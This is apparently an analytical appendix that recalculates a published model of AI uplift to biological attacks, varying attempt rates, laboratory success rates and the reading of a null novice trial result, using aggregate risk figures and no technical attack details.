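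The result depends so much on the pattern because only people already close to the threshold can cross it. With an equal gain of 0.5, those are the people between 2.5 and 3, about one person in 200. The average gain measured in a trial therefore mostly reflects the gains of everyone else.

The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The exact figures deserve little weight because skill has several parts that don't rise and fall together, and real skill may not follow a bell curve so far from the average.

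### Recalculating the GovAI model

The table below multiplies the inputs in Righetti's summary table to get the expected number of attempts each year by people able to carry out the attack. It leaves out the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths, which are the same for all three of his groups.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Other actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |
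| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% | |
| People able to do it | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 | 152,100 |
| Attempts per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
| Expected attempts a year | 0.60% | 0.20% | 0.07% | 0.87% |

The total of 0.87 percent is equivalent to one attempt by a capable person every 115 years. About 70 percent of it comes from people with doctorates, although they are only 13 percent of the capable people.

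The calculation treats the operational figures as success rates, as the body of Righetti's report does, although his summary table labels them as the share caught or stopped. Taking the label literally would barely change the total, to 0.83 percent, but it would cut the PhDs' share to 36 percent and make STEM bachelors the largest source even without AI. The body of the report also uses slightly lower figures for some inputs, which give a total of 0.77 percent and a PhD share of 76 percent.

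The next table changes the inputs a few at a time, using the values from Righetti's AI scenario.

| What AI changes | Expected attempts a year | Multiple of the starting total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87% | 1 |
| PhDs' laboratory success, from 20% to 40% | 1.47% | 1.7 |
| STEM bachelors' laboratory success, from 1% to 11% | 2.85% | 3.3 |
| Other actors' laboratory success, from 0.1% to 1% | 1.46% | 1.7 |
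| Laboratory success of both less-trained groups | 3.44% | 4.0 |
| Laboratory success of all three groups | 4.04% | 4.7 |
| All three, and the less-trained groups try twice as often | 6.88% | 7.9 |

Helping only the PhDs multiplies the total by 1.7, and helping only the other two groups multiplies it by 4. Helping all three multiplies it by 4.7. This is the average of the groups' increases in success, weighted by each group's starting share of the attempts. Success doubles for PhDs, rises elevenfold for STEM bachelors and rises tenfold for other actors. STEM bachelors then account for 63 percent of the total, and the PhDs' share falls to 18 percent.

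Only the row for STEM bachelors corresponds to something Righetti's proposed laboratory trial would measure. He inferred the rest, reasoning for example that a model able to help graduates that much would probably help people with doctorates too. Some of his reviewers thought raising the attempt rates was too speculative. The multiple is 4.7 if attempt rates stay the same and 34 if they rise tenfold among the less-trained groups.

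### Single best guesses and simulated results

Righetti's published results are somewhat lower than these products. Multiplying 0.87 percent by his 20 percent chance of an epidemic gives a yearly risk of 0.17 percent, compared with his published 0.15 percent. In the full scenario, the product is 1.4 percent, compared with his 1.05 percent. The increase is therefore eightfold using the products and sevenfold using his results.

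The tables above multiply one best guess for each input, while Righetti's figures are medians from 100,000 simulations, each drawing every input at random from its range. The two methods give different results because most of the ranges have a long upper end. For example, his range for deaths in an epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If the values follow a log-normal distribution, which he often assumes, the median is 1 million and the average is about 2.7 million. His best guess of 2.5 million is close to the average, so multiplying the best guesses gives a higher result, about 4,300 expected deaths a year without AI, than the simulations' median of 2,000.

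The simulated results are better for stating the overall risk because they include the uncertainty. The products are easier to break into their parts, so they are more useful for seeing which group most affects the result.

### Changing the attempt rates

The table below varies only the PhDs' attempt rate, using Righetti's best guess and both ends of his range.

| PhDs' attempts per million a year | Starting total | PhDs' share of it | AI helps only PhDs | AI helps only the other two groups | Full scenario |
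|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.32% | 19% | ×1.2 | ×8.9 | ×18 |
| 0.3 | 0.87% | 70% | ×1.7 | ×4.0 | ×7.9 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 96% | ×2.0 | ×1.4 | ×2.8 |

At the low end of the range of assumed attempt rates for PhDs, they are as likely to try as people with STEM bachelor's degrees, and almost all of the danger from AI comes from its help to people with less training. At the high end, a model that helped only PhDs would add more risk than one that helped only everyone else. The two models would add equal risk if PhDs made attempts at a rate of about 1.3 per million a year, which is well within the range.

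Righetti's reviewers disagreed about whether training makes people more or less willing to attack. Four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to radicalise, for example because they tend to be better off, and two argued the opposite. One objected to the idea that people without a STEM degree are thirty times less likely to attempt an attack than people with doctorates. Guarding against skilled users matters a great deal if Righetti was right to rate PhDs so much more likely to try, but if the four reviewers were right, the case for concentrating on novices is stronger than his numbers suggest.

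The multiple and the size of the increase again move in opposite directions. Between the top and bottom rows, the multiple for the full scenario falls from 18 to 2.8, but the increase grows from about 5.5 to 11.4 percentage points. A company that sets its threshold as a multiple of existing risk would therefore be most alarmed when trained people rarely attack, while one that sets it as a number of deaths would be most alarmed when they often do.

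### What a null result in novices changes

The Active Site trial found no reliable difference (a null result) between the AI group and the internet group on its main outcome, the completion of all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues report that the AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Using a pooled model, they estimate the ratio for the same outcome at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

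A null result for novices makes their term in the reweighting formula close to zero and leaves the other terms unchanged. Suppose AI gives novices no gain and trained people a gain of 20 points. The average gain is then 1 point if 5 percent of attackers are trained and 6 points if 30 percent are. The novices' gain is also uncertain, because the AI group finished 1.4 points behind with a margin of error of roughly 7 or 8 points, so a gain of about 6 points would be hard to exclude.

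Under the bell curve, the same gain in skill can have a modest effect on an easier task and a larger one on a harder task. In the Active Site trial, 6.6 percent of the internet group finished, which puts the trial's threshold about 1.5 standard deviations above the average volunteer. If AI had raised everyone's skill by 0.5 standard deviations, about 16 percent of the AI group would have finished, or 2.4 times as many. That is near the top of both intervals, so the trial nearly rules out a gain of that size. The same gain would multiply successes by 4.6 on a real attack with a threshold of 3 standard deviations.

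A trial of the harder task itself would have trouble detecting this increase. Even though AI has more than quadrupled the success rate, to 0.62 percent, there is a 62 percent chance that none of the 77 people in the AI group succeeds. Large gains would still be obvious. If AI added 2 to everyone's skill, about 12 of the 77 would succeed, and a result of zero would be almost impossible.

Righetti's proposed trial has a milder form of the same problem. He describes 100 people with STEM degrees who have three months and $100,000 to complete the laboratory work. If half of them get current AI, and it raises the success rate from 1 to 11 percent as in his scenario, the expected number of successes is 0.5 in the control group and 5.5 in the AI group. Such a trial has, at best, about an even chance of producing a statistically significant result. He also assumes that a second team can replicate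 the finding, which protects against a false alarm but not against missing a real effect.

In the GovAI model, a null result in novices removes most of the increase. Even if the success rates of both less-trained groups were multiplied by 2.35, the top of the pooled model's interval, the total would be multiplied by only 1.4, compared with 4 in the scenario where AI helps just those two groups. This is good evidence against that scenario for mid-2025 models, provided that people with STEM degrees would gain no more than the volunteers, who were mostly still undergraduates. The bell curve weakens this evidence a little, because the total doubles if a real attack is so much harder than the trial that the 2.35 becomes about 4.5.

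The starting total is still 0.87 percent, because it describes the danger without AI, and AI's possible help to PhDs would still multiply that total by 1.7. Attempt rates can also rise if beginners wrongly believe that a chatbot has made them capable. Doubling the attempts of the two less-trained groups without raising their success rates multiplies the total by 1.3, or by 2 if AI also helps the PhDs.

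A null result is more reassuring when trained people rarely attack. If the null is true for both less-trained groups and their attempt rates don't change, the full scenario falls from 18 times the starting total to 1.2 times when PhDs attempt attacks at a rate of 0.03 per million a year, but only from 2.8 times to 2 times when PhDs attempt them at 3 per million.
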